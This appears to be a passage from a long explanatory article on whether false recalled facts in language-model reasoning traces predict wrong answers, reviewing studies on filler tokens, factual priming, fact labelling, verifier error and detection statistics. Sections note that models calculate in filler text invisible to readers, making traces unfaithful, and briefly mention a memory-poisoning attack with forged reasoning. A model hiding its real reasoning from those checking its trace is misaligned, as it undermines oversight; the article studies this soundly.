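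The difference may be small for someone who asks once and takes the answer. In another part of the study, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only 1.7 and 1.5 points above filler. The comparison is inexact because that part left out 2.5% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 3.9% of the EntityQuestions ones, but filler seems to account for most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy.

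Work on other models supports the idea that they can calculate while producing or reading filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer, which improved two large open models' performance on tasks such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The researchers could often read the retrieved fact from the model's internal state at the dots. When they copied that state from one question into another, the second answer shifted towards the first, so the model was using what it had calculated there.

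Filler does not help every model or every task. Brauer and colleagues found that it did not improve a third large open model's results on the addition tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the benefit depends on the kind of filler and the prompt, and that some fillers work partly by switching the model into a different way of responding.

### Related facts

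The second explanation is that the facts themselves help, because writing down related facts makes a stored answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call this *factual priming*. They took the name from research on human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

To test the facts fairly, separate from everything else in the trace, the researchers used the extracted and filtered lists from the previous section. They removed answer-revealing statements twice, once for the correct answer and once for the model's original answer, because a list that revealed a wrong answer would also distort the test.

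They gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining list either in place of its reasoning trace or, with reasoning switched off, as background information in the prompt. Each version had a control that replaced the facts with filler of similar length. In both versions, the model did considerably better with the facts. The short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that full reasoning gave. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

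The control for the second version used the sentence "There is no factual information in the context", repeated many times, as filler. That sentence has a meaning, so it could have affected the model in some other way. But the first version used "Let me think." as its filler, and the facts outperformed the filler there too.

A list could also help by mentioning the answer in passing, which the main filter allowed. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank, so some of the original gain came from the answer appearing in the list, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than filler.

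Even the stricter filter cannot remove every hint, because the model wrote the facts during a full reasoning trace. It may have settled on an answer partway through and then written facts that fit it. The experiment shows that the lists help, but it doesn't show that the model would have written equally helpful lists without the calculations in that trace.

### The tenth king of Nepal

Gekhman and colleagues follow the question about the tenth king of Nepal through all of these conditions:

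1. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong.
2. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.
3. The researchers extracted the facts from that trace and removed the one that named Birendra as the tenth king.
4. They switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts, including the first nine kings. The model answered correctly.
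5. They replaced the facts with filler of similar length. The model answered "King Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah", who was the seventh king.

The extra length alone changed the answer, but correcting it required the facts. In an article for Google Research, Gekhman and colleagues show that the model again answers the same question correctly when reasoning is left on and the list of facts replaces the reasoning trace.

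The list probably helps both by bringing up names connected with the answer and by replacing a hard question with an easier one. A model that has just read the first nine kings in order only has to name the next king, instead of recalling who was tenth. That is partly reasoning, like counting along the recited digits of π. A list of an author's other books would not narrow down the author's birthday in this way, so this example may make priming look more powerful than it is for most questions.

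A list of kings is easy to check because each king's place in the order is easy to look up, and a missing or repeated king would be a clear reason to doubt the answer. A mistake in the list could also mislead the model in the same way that a correct list helps it. This may be one reason traces with false facts end in wrong answers more often.

### What the recalled facts leave out

The priming experiment gives a checker good reason to look at recalled facts. The researchers changed only the supplied text, and the answers improved when that text contained facts, which means the facts influenced the answers. But the improvement was an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether the facts affected any particular answer.

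The filler experiment shows that the list is not a complete account of how the model reached its answer, because part of the gain comes from calculations that don't appear in the text. In the Pennington example, reasoning corrected a wrong answer, but the trace contained no useful facts to check. If the same kind of hidden calculation had produced 2019 instead of 2018, a checker would have found no false fact to warn them of the error.

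A trace that does contain facts may still not be faithful. If a model correctly lists where Pennington worked and then gives a year, it may have retrieved the year without using the list.

A user can reduce hidden calculation by copying the design of the priming experiment. The user first asks for a short list of facts, then starts a new conversation with reasoning off, supplies the list and asks the question. The model then cannot draw on a long reasoning trace that the user never saw. This lowers accuracy somewhat, since Gemini-2.5-Flash did better when the list replaced its reasoning trace than when reasoning was off. Some hidden calculation also remains, because the model still processes every token of the list, and that extra calculation could help even if the facts did not.

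Researchers can also look inside the model. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from the positions of meaningless dots, so calculations that leave no trace in the text can sometimes be read. But their method needs access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

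## How recalled facts are labelled

Before anyone can use recalled facts as a warning sign, a person or program has to turn the model's text into a list of facts and decide which are true. The rules for doing this make a large difference. Suppose someone again asks a model who was British prime minister when the Eiffel Tower opened, and in this invented answer the model writes:

1. To answer this, I need to know when the tower opened and who was in office at the time.
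2. The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened to the public in 1889.
3. Lord Salisbury, a Conservative, became prime minister for the second time in 1886 and left office in 1888.
4. William Gladstone, a Liberal, replaced him in 1888.
5. So Gladstone was prime minister when the tower opened.

The model gets one date wrong. The correct year for Salisbury leaving office is 1892. The text's recall accuracy can be 0%, 33% or 75%, depending on the labelling rules.

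### From running text to a list of facts

Splitting a model's text into steps is easy if the model marks them. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, 2026) needed labelled steps to train PULSE, a small program that predicts from a model's internal state whether the step the model has just written contains a factual error. They told the model to begin each step with "Step". A program then cut the text at those points and discarded anything that did not fit the format.

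Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to extract the facts from the model's freely written traces. They chose a more capable model than the one that wrote the traces because their whole analysis depended on this step. Their prompt defines a fact as a complete sentence that gives a specific piece of information and makes sense by itself. "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik" fits this definition, but "Marie Curie" doesn't because it is only a name, and "The year is 2001" doesn't because a reader can't tell what the year refers to.

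Line 1 of the invented answer is a plan, so this definition excludes it. In line 4, the extractor has to replace "him" with "Salisbury", because a reader who sees only that line can't tell who "him" is. If the extractor chose the wrong name, the verifier would reject a claim that the model never made.

Gekhman and colleagues next deleted any statement whose information was already all in the question. Line 2 stays because the question mentions the opening but not the year.

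Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, trained two small models on invented news articles about real people, companies and places. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about the news and had them recall relevant information before answering. The researchers read 100 of these recall steps by hand and found that 25% only copied or rephrased the question and its options. Unless such steps are set aside, a model can get credit for remembering what it has just read. The researchers sorted the rest of the content into memories the articles supported and memories the model had hallucinated.

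In one recall step, a model correctly recalled an invented story that the rugby coach Jamie Joseph was suspended for contacting players during a match. But it got the opponent and year wrong, giving Scotland instead of South Korea and 2025 instead of 2026. All 100 recall steps came from questions the models had answered correctly, so the shares may differ for wrong answers.

A third filter removes statements that give away the answer. Gekhman and colleagues had already done this for their priming experiment, and they checked the facts from the same lists. Here the filter serves a different purpose, which is to keep false facts from seeming to predict wrong answers better than they do. Line 5, for example, is false because it states the wrong answer. If such lines counted as recalled facts, every trace that contained its wrong final answer in an earlier line would contain a false fact.

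This filter is for researchers who want to measure the warning signal. A user who only wants to know whether Gladstone is the right answer should check line 5 too.

### Trace, step or claim

After filtering, lines 2, 3 and 4 remain. They contain eight *atomic claims*, which are the smallest statements that a checker can judge true or false by themselves:

- Line 2: the tower is in Paris; it opened to the public in 1889.
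- Line 3: Salisbury was a Conservative; he became prime minister for the second time in 1886; he left office in 1888.
- Line 4: Gladstone was a Liberal; he replaced Salisbury; he did so in 1888.

Only the two claims with the date 1888 are false. The score depends on whether the checker judges the whole trace, each step, or each claim.

| Unit | Number judged | Number with no false claim | Recall accuracy |
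|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Step | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Atomic claim | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The simplest rule, which Gekhman and colleagues use, labels a whole trace as hallucinated if any fact in it is false. This penalizes models that recall more facts. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being true, a trace with two facts will be clean about 90% of the time, but a trace with 20 facts only about 36% of the time. Li and Goyal's results also look worse in larger units, since the articles supported 58% of the recalled details but only 35% of the recall steps were free of hallucinated details.

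Judging each step shows roughly where the text went wrong, but one false claim makes a step fail, however many true claims it contains. In the example, line 3 fails even though two of its three claims are true. Atmakuru and Goyal use a similar rule for sentences. They found a hallucinated fact in 25–55% of the sentences in their models' reasoning, which does not mean that 25–55% of the facts were false.

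Labelling each atomic claim gives the most detail, but trivial claims can raise the score. The tower's location and the two men's parties are irrelevant to the answer. Without those three claims, recall accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

Labelling also needs a rule for repeated errors. Lines 3 and 4 give the same wrong date for the same event, and counting that error once would raise the score from six out of eight to six out of seven, or 86%. Zhao and colleagues count a false claim as an error every time the model states it, but they do not penalise a valid inference just because its premise is false. Under their rule, "If Gladstone took office in 1888, he was prime minister in 1889" would pass because it doesn't assert that he took office then. Line 5 would fail because it states unconditionally that Gladstone was prime minister.

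One example of the rule is a question about how blood flow in the veins of the leg looks on an ultrasound scan. The correct answer is "monophasic", but the model chose "triphasic", a pattern typical of arteries outside the trunk. The first four of its seven steps contain no error, but the last three all count as errors. Step 5 states that flow in these veins is usually triphasic, step 6 invents a mechanism involving the valves, and step 7 repeats that the flow is triphasic while choosing the answer.

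Four of the seven steps pass, or 57%. One of those four, the first step, contains only a plan to consider how blood flows in the leg and how the scan displays it. If a checker excluded that step because it contains no recalled fact, the score would be three out of six, or 50%.

Another option is to judge everything the model has written so far. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses Claude 4.5 to give each step two labels, one for the step itself and one for the whole trace up to that point. In one set of 58,619 steps, 38.80% of the steps were labelled as hallucinated themselves, while 58.96% had a trace labelled as hallucinated up to that point. The two labels can differ because a correct step can follow an error that the model has not yet corrected.

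If a model retracts a false statement, the checker has to decide whether the statement still counts as an error. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a trace in which the model corrects itself is technically entirely factual. But an extractor that pulls out "Mount Everest is in Arizona" without the retraction will give the verifier a false claim. A checker who reads the whole passage would probably not count it as an error.

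### Evidence and verdicts

Gekhman and colleagues had 200,000 traces, far too many for people to check, so they used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search as the verifier. The same model had written the traces. The verifier received one fact at a time, without the question, the answer or the rest of the trace, and chose one of four labels.

| Label | When the verifier should use it |
|---|---|
| Correct | It finds supporting evidence |
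| Incorrect | It finds contradicting evidence, or finds no evidence |
| Illegal | The statement makes no sense without more context |
| Unknown | The evidence is inconclusive |

The label "incorrect" covers false claims and some unsupported ones. If the verifier searched for "Lord Salisbury never climbed the Eiffel Tower" and found no evidence for or against it, it would have to mark the claim incorrect. Some of the "hallucinated" traces in this study may therefore contain only true facts that are hard to find online.

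The same rule is less of a problem when a person makes the final decision. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that splits each reasoning step into small queries and searches the web for evidence. It flags a step as a factual error if the sources conflict or it finds none. The tool is designed to miss as few errors as possible, and users can look at the evidence and overrule the flag.

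In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators compared answers with supplied documents and labelled each sentence "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary". Sentences labelled "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned" both count against the answer, but the paper keeps the original labels, so researchers can later count only proven errors without relabelling the sentences.

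The verifier can abstain by labelling a fact "illegal" or "unknown". Gekhman and colleagues discarded traces that contained no facts or contained facts that the verifier could not judge.

To test the verifier, the researchers checked ten facts it had labelled correct and ten it had labelled incorrect, and agreed with all 20 labels. They estimate its accuracy at about 100%, but the sample is too small to establish that. If only 74% of either kind of label were right, a check of ten would still find no mistakes about one time in 20.

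Even a low error rate would matter, because a trace is labelled as hallucinated if the verifier rejects a single fact. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true facts, and its mistakes were independent, it would label 40% of clean traces with ten facts as hallucinated. These mislabelled traces would make the hallucinated group look more like the clean one, so the real difference between them could be larger than the one Gekhman and colleagues measured. The check also covered only facts that had reached the verifier, so it did not measure how many false statements the extractor had missed.

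### The Knowledge Index

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) defines a score for the knowledge in medical reasoning, called the *Knowledge Index*. GPT-4o first splits the reasoning into steps. The program then goes through three stages for each step:

1. *Extraction.* GPT-4o identifies the medical knowledge in the step and turns it into a question. If the step contains none, for example because it only describes the patient, GPT-4o writes "None".
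2. *Retrieval.* The program uses the question to find relevant passages in a database of medical textbooks.
3. *Judgement.* GPT-4o decides whether the step is consistent with those passages, and the program records true or false.

If a trace has t steps, and consistencyᵢ is 1 when step i is consistent with the textbooks and 0 when it is not, the index is

KI = (1/t) Σ consistencyᵢ, summed over i = 1 to t.

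In one example, a model correctly links a patient's hearing loss to chemotherapy, then names carboplatin as the cause and attributes its action to free radicals. Carboplatin actually works by cross-linking DNA. A suitable second-stage question would be "How does carboplatin work?" The textbook answer would contradict the step, so the step would score 0.

Searching with a question has an advantage over searching with the model's own claim, because a search based on the claim, such as "carboplatin free radicals", could return a passage that mentions both without explaining how the drug works. A careless judge might take that passage as support.

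The index measures the share of acceptable steps, so a step with one error among five claims gets the same 0 as a step that is entirely false. The score also depends on how the program treats steps marked "None", because the formula divides by all t steps. Suppose a trace has six steps, of which two are marked "None" because they contain no medical knowledge, three are consistent with the textbooks and one is inconsistent. The score is 75% if the program leaves out the "None" steps, 83% if it counts them as consistent and 50% if it counts them as inconsistent.

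The judge, GPT-4o, also cannot abstain, so it must label a fact true or false even when the database returns a passage on the wrong subject. The paper does not report how often a human expert would agree with GPT-4o's labels. The index is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same procedure than for estimating how much of their medical knowledge is true. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 49.71% on five medical benchmarks before medical training and 63.40% after training on about 40,000 worked answers.

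### Labels that people assign

Human experts can judge qualities that a search cannot settle, such as whether a model has understood the question. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, had a medical expert read 50 traces that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had written for questions from the US medical licensing exam. The expert looked for six patterns:

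| Skill | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Correct reasoning step | Incorrect reasoning step |
| Recall of knowledge | Correct recall | Incorrect or insufficient knowledge |
| Reading comprehension | Correct comprehension | Incorrect comprehension |

One question describes a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and a particular chromosome abnormality, and asks which factor most strongly suggests a poor outcome. Noticing the abnormality in the question takes reading comprehension. Knowing that it is dangerous takes recall, because that isn't in the question. Choosing it over the boy's age, fever and first symptoms takes reasoning.

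The expert marked a pattern if it appeared at least once in a trace, so a trace could have both a success and a failure for the same skill. The expert found correct recall in 36 of the 50 traces and incorrect or insufficient knowledge in 29, so at least 15 traces had both.

This makes the scheme good at showing that a model can recall medical knowledge, but poor at measuring how much of what it recalls is true. A trace with one true fact and nine false ones gets the same two recall labels as a trace with nine true facts and one false one. The failure label also covers missing knowledge, so a trace that mentions the boy's abnormality but never says that it is dangerous could receive this label without containing a false statement. The figure of 29 out of 50 is therefore not a hallucination rate, although the expert found this pattern more often before wrong answers.

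Liu and colleagues had two experts in language processing rate the short statements from generated knowledge prompting on four separate scales:

- *Grammaticality:* whether the statement is grammatical, understandable despite errors, or gibberish.
- *Relevance:* whether it shares a topic or an important concept with the question.
- *Factuality:* whether it is mostly correct. "A human hand has four fingers and a thumb" counts as factual, although some people's hands differ. "A rectangle is a shape with two equal sides" does not.
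- *Helpfulness:* whether it supports the right answer, supports a wrong one, or does neither.

With separate scales, a rater can record that a statement is true but useless. For example, one question asks how many toes a maned sloth has on each limb. The statement that this sloth is a mammal, and that mammals have four limbs, is relevant because it concerns the same animal, but neutral on the helpfulness scale because it does not mention toes. "Arachnids have eight legs" is helpful for a question about spiders, even though it does not mention them. A rater needs to know the right answer to judge helpfulness, but not to judge factuality.

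The allowance for exceptions suits commonsense statements, which are rarely true in every case. It would be too generous for dates and names. "Salisbury left office in 1888" gives the wrong year, so it shouldn't count as mostly correct even though it names the right man.

Liu and colleagues rated up to 50 statements from each of two benchmarks. They chose only statements that changed the model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the sample does not represent everything the model wrote. They did not tell the raters which kind of change a statement had caused. Raters who knew that a statement had led to a wrong answer might have looked harder for faults in the statement.

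### How often labellers agree

When two people label the same items, they will sometimes agree by luck. If each of them marked half the items false at random, they would still agree about half the time. *Kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

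The raters in Liu and colleagues' study reached an agreement score of 0.57, which the researchers call moderate. Agreement was higher in two studies that labelled whole answers instead of recalled facts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains any false claim. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. In *CrossHallu* (2026), an annotator fluent in Arabic and English labelled 180 answers that GPT-4o had already judged, without seeing its labels.

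| Source | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two experts | Up to 100 statements | κ = 0.57 |
| *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* | Two annotators | 300 answers | 90.3% agreement, κ = 0.81 |
| *CrossHallu* | GPT-4o and one annotator | 180 answers | 91.1% agreement, κ = 0.82 |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Verifier and a manual check | 20 facts | All 20 labels accurate |
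| Zhao and colleagues | GPT and student reviewers | About 400 steps | More than 95% of labels accurate |

The higher figures do not show that whole answers are easier to label than recalled facts, because the annotator in *CrossHallu* had a reference answer to compare with each response, which settles most cases quickly. Recalled facts rarely come with a reference. Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if they relied on the same mistaken web page.

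### What can bias the labels

Showing the labeller the right answer is one source of bias. Zhao and colleagues used a GPT model to label 4,348 steps for training PULSE and 5,740 for testing it. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the full chain of reasoning. Having the answer can help the model catch errors it might otherwise miss, such as "triphasic" in a step about blood flow in the leg when the correct answer is "monophasic". But it may also lead the model to reject true steps because they point towards the wrong choice. The prompt instructs the model not to mark a step incorrect merely because the final answer is wrong, but the model may not always comply.

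*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses the correctness of the final answer to guide its labels. It also removes traces that look like logical paradoxes, such as a "severe logical epiphany", which seems to mean a sudden leap from bad reasoning to a right answer. These labels may be useful for training a detector, but they would be a poor basis for measuring how often false facts lead to wrong answers, because the labelling procedure itself makes the two coincide more often. The verifier that Gekhman and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is not given the question or the answer.

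Uneven checking can create a similar bias. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two graduate students reviewed the GPT labels by splitting steps into atomic claims, looking up medical or biological references and correcting the mistakes they found. They reviewed every chain that ended in a wrong answer, but only a sample of 100 questions with right answers. In that sample, they found that more than 95% of the step labels were accurate.

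Even with that figure, the labeller could have missed many errors if errors are rare. Suppose that 10% of the steps before right answers contain a false claim. A labeller that missed half of those false claims and made no other mistakes would still be 95% accurate. The students would have fixed such labelling mistakes before wrong answers but left most of them in place before right ones, so false facts would seem to precede right answers less often than they do.

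Dropping vague claims can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model in the invented answer had avoided the date 1888 and written that Salisbury "left office after a time" and that Gladstone "replaced him later". A verifier might abstain on the first claim and accept the second. Every claim it judged would then be true, but the model would still answer "Gladstone" because it relied on the same wrong date for the change of government.

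Gekhman and colleagues avoid this error by discarding the whole trace when the verifier can't judge a fact. But longer traces are more likely to contain such a fact, so they are discarded more often. The study's results mostly describe traces made up of specific statements that a web search can confirm or refute.

A third problem is that no reference is complete. Zhao and colleagues gave a model passages from a public collection of about 160,000 textbook extracts while it answered 500 questions about difficult medical cases. Its accuracy fell from 51.4% without the passages to between 42.4% and 47.6% with them, depending on the method that decided when to search. They attribute the drop to missing facts and irrelevant passages. The experiment tested answers rather than labels, but a verifier that relied on the same extracts would have the same gaps. The Knowledge Index also relies on textbooks,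 so it could mark a true but specialised claim as inconsistent because the right passage is missing.

Li and Goyal largely avoid this problem because they created the news themselves. They know which articles the models read about each invented event, so they can be confident that a detail about the event is a hallucination if none of those articles contain it. Checkers of ordinary closed-book answers don't have a complete list of the texts that could confirm a claim. However, Li and Goyal's categories only test whether those articles support a claim, and the articles might not support something true that a model recalled about a person from its earlier training.

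A verifier can misread a page even when it has the right one. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classifies the mistakes of a small verifier with about a billion weights. The verifier sometimes accepted a claim because its wording resembled the source, confused dates or negations, or failed to combine information from several sentences. It also rejected claims with several parts when the source supported most but not all of the parts, and invented justifications that the source did not contain.

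Line 4 of the invented answer could cause the first two mistakes. Gladstone replaced Salisbury twice, in 1886 and in 1892, so a search would return many pages with almost the same words but a different date. Splitting the line into atomic claims would help, because the verifier could then accept that Gladstone replaced Salisbury and check the date separately. Larger verifiers may make fewer of these mistakes, but they still need to be tested on claims that get only one date or name wrong.

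When only one expert labels the traces, readers can't tell whether a pattern in the labels comes from the model or from the labeller's habits. The expert in Liévin and colleagues' study was also one of its authors and helped to design it. No second expert labelled the same traces, so nobody knows how many of the 29 traces marked for incorrect or insufficient knowledge someone else would have marked the same way. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* also uses one annotator's labels for its main results, but it gives some idea of the uncertainty because a second annotator disagreed with the first on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled.

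Even trained annotators make mistakes. After two rounds of training, individual annotators in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, the label was right 89% of the time. That figure excludes sentences on which the two disagreed, which still need a third opinion or an "unknown" label. The researchers suspect that long documents made the task unusually hard.

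## How well recall accuracy predicts a wrong answer

A false recalled fact is a useful warning only if it precedes wrong answers much more often than right ones. To measure this, researchers sort answers into four groups.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | a | b |
| Without a warning | c | d |

Three scores follow from these counts:

- detection rate = a / (a + c), the share of wrong answers that the warning catches
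- false alarm rate = b / (b + d), the share of right answers that it flags
- precision = a / (a + b), the share of flagged answers that are wrong

A user who has just seen a warning mainly needs to know its precision, which depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of all answers that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = Dw / (Dw + F(1 − w)).

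The invented warning in the first section flagged 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Because the model was wrong 40% of the time, the warning's precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, was 67%. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time, precision would drop to 14%.

### Two early results

Sun and colleagues tested RECITE, their recitation method, on 1,024 questions from the TriviaQA quiz benchmark and reported results for each of the four groups. A program checked whether each passage contained the words of the correct answer. These results are for UL2, their 20-billion-parameter model, before any voting.

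| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer missing from the passage | 46.44% | 12.10% |
| Correct answer in the passage | 7.87% | 33.60% |

If a missing answer counts as the warning, the scores are:

- detection rate = 46.44 / (46.44 + 7.87) = 86%
- false alarm rate = 12.10 / (12.10 + 33.60) = 26%
- precision = 46.44 / (46.44 + 12.10) = 79%

The other model they analysed this way, OPT-30B, gives similar figures: 83%, 29% and 79%.

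No user could have received this warning, because the program needs the correct answer to produce it. Anyone who has that answer can compare it with the model's without the warning. The label depends only on whether the passage contains the correct answer, so it flags accurate passages that omit the answer and misses errors in passages that include it.

The label can show where the method went wrong. After a vote among 20 answers, UL2 was wrong on 46.6% of the questions. In a little under half of those cases, none of the 20 passages contained the correct answer. In almost as many, at least one of the 20 answers was right but lost the vote. Fixing the first kind of failure requires better recall, and fixing the second requires a better way to choose among answers.

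Liévin and colleagues used a label that does not depend on matching the correct answer. A medical expert found incorrect or insufficient knowledge in 25 of the 34 traces that led to wrong answers and 4 of the 16 that led to right ones. The expert also marked errors in reasoning and reading, so all three kinds of error can be compared as predictors of a wrong answer.

| Warning | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
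|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 74% | 25% | 86% |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 85% | 13% | 94% |
| Incorrect reading of the question | 50% | 6% | 94% |

The precision figures look high partly because 68% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every trace would have achieved 68% precision. On both of the other scores, bad reasoning predicted a wrong answer better than bad knowledge did, so checking only the recalled facts would have missed the stronger signal. However, these were exam questions about patients, which need more reasoning than a question about a date.

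The sample also has only 16 right answers, so a 95% confidence interval for the 25% false alarm rate runs from about 7% to 52%. And 47% of the traces before wrong answers never narrowed the options down to one, so a reader could have distrusted those traces without checking any facts.

### An audit of 2,000 questions

Gekhman and colleagues measured the signal on a much larger scale in 2026. They sampled 100 answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash for each of their 2,000 questions, used a program with web search to label the recalled facts, and pooled the traces from all the questions in each benchmark.

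| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers after a clean trace | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Right answers after a hallucinated trace | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Wrong answers after a clean trace | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Wrong answers after a hallucinated trace | 73.6% | 67.8% |

The last row gives the precision of the warning, which is the share of answers following a false fact that were wrong. On EntityQuestions, an answer was more than twice as likely to be wrong after a false fact as after only true facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the difference was 15 percentage points, and 58.6% of answers that followed only true facts were still wrong.

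Calculating the detection rate from these percentages also requires the share of traces that were hallucinated, which can be roughly estimated from the study's other results. Across all SimpleQA-Verified traces that stated facts, average accuracy was 30.2%. This is much closer to the 26.4% for hallucinated traces than to the 41.4% for clean ones, which suggests that about three-quarters were hallucinated. The same reasoning suggests that about one-third were hallucinated for EntityQuestions.

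| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of traces that were hallucinated | 75% | 33% |
| Estimated detection rate | 79% | 54% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 66% | 18% |

The estimates are inexact because the 30.2% weights every question equally, while the pooled figures give more weight to questions with more usable traces. But they show that the warning's main error differs by dataset. On SimpleQA-Verified, it catches most wrong answers but also flags about two-thirds of the right ones. It rarely flags a right answer on EntityQuestions, but it misses almost half of the wrong ones.

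A single number, the *odds ratio*, makes it easier to compare the studies. It is the odds of a wrong answer with a warning divided by the odds without one:

odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d).

An uninformative warning has an odds ratio of 1. The ratio does not require an estimate of how many traces were hallucinated.

| Study and warning | Odds ratio | What the labeller could know about the right answer |
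|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, answer missing from passage | 16.4 | The label depends on it |
| Liévin and colleagues, incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 8.3 | A medical expert could often work it out |
| Gekhman and colleagues, EntityQuestions, false fact | 5.2 | The verifier did not see the question or answer |
| Gekhman and colleagues, SimpleQA-Verified, false fact | 2.0 | The verifier did not see the question or answer |

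Recall accuracy predicts wrong answers less well when the labeller knows less about the correct answer. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain part of the difference. The lower figures are still the better guide for users, because they don't know the answer either.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Pooling traces from different questions can make false facts look more harmful than they are. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each. It gets the easy question right 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, whether or not it recalls a false fact. The easy question produces 90 clean traces and 10 hallucinated ones, while the hard question produces 10 clean and 90 hallucinated. In the pooled results, 73% of clean traces lead to a right answer but only 17% of hallucinated ones do, even though false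 facts didn't affect accuracy on either question.

The verifier's rules could widen the gap in the same way, because the verifier marks a fact incorrect if it finds no supporting evidence. Questions about obscure subjects are probably harder to answer, and true facts about those subjects are probably harder to find online.

Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for each question separately. They used only questions with at least 10 traces of each kind, and dropped those where the answers were always right or always wrong after both kinds. They plotted each remaining question by its accuracy after clean traces (horizontal axis) and after hallucinated traces (vertical axis). If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a diagonal line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they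 take as evidence that hallucinated traces lead to correct answers less often even on the same question.

This comparison controls for every property of the question, such as its difficulty, its wording and how obscure its subject is, but not for differences between traces. A longer trace has more chances to include a false fact, and its length may also be a sign that the model was struggling. A model that has already settled on a wrong answer might also write false facts to fit it.

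The slope is also weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone can push it below 1. Suppose false facts make no difference, and the model's true accuracy is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. With only 10 clean traces per question, random errors in measured accuracy would spread the points out horizontally and flatten the fitted line to a slope of about 0.83. With 50, the slope would be about 0.96. Every question in the study had at least 10, so chance may explain only part of the result. The average difference in accuracy between the two kinds of trace would be a better measure, since random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

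Even a reliable difference would not show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the model produced both. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment that has yet to be done, in which researchers would plant supported, unsupported and refuted premises, vary whether the model gets an independent correction, and count how often it reuses those premises. The most direct evidence they found comes from an attack in which forged reasoning, stored in a system's memory, later shaped its output. The attack shows that a planted error can spread, but not how often a model's own errors spread.

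### Choosing the clean traces

If clean traces lead to right answers more often, a system could generate several traces and answer only from a clean one. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with the 100 traces they already had for each question. For each question, they calculated the share of right answers among all the traces, among those that stated facts, and among those whose facts were all true, then averaged each share over the questions.

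| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing clean traces raised accuracy by 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. But 2.3 of the 3.4 points, and 1.5 of the 2.9, came from choosing traces that stated any facts, true or not. Checking whether the facts were true added only the remaining 1.1 and 1.4 points.

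This result is better evidence than the slopes that false facts and wrong answers are linked within a question. Every row of the table covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. The last step understates the gap between clean and hallucinated traces because the middle row includes both kinds. Even so, the gap within a question is probably much smaller than the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points, which probably come mostly from differences in question difficulty.

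A false fact is a more useful warning to a user with one answer than to a system that has to choose among several answers to the same question. The user usually doesn't know how hard the question is for the model. A false fact is a sign that it is hard, which is a good reason to distrust the answer whatever caused the error. The system gains nothing from learning that the question is hard, so it can use only the smaller difference between traces.

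The simulation also leaves out questions for which any of the three groups was empty, which reduced the totals to 975 and 961. A real system would need a way to handle questions for which it never produced a clean trace. It would also need a verifier with web access to check every fact, and that verifier could often search for the answer directly.

### Counting how many facts are true

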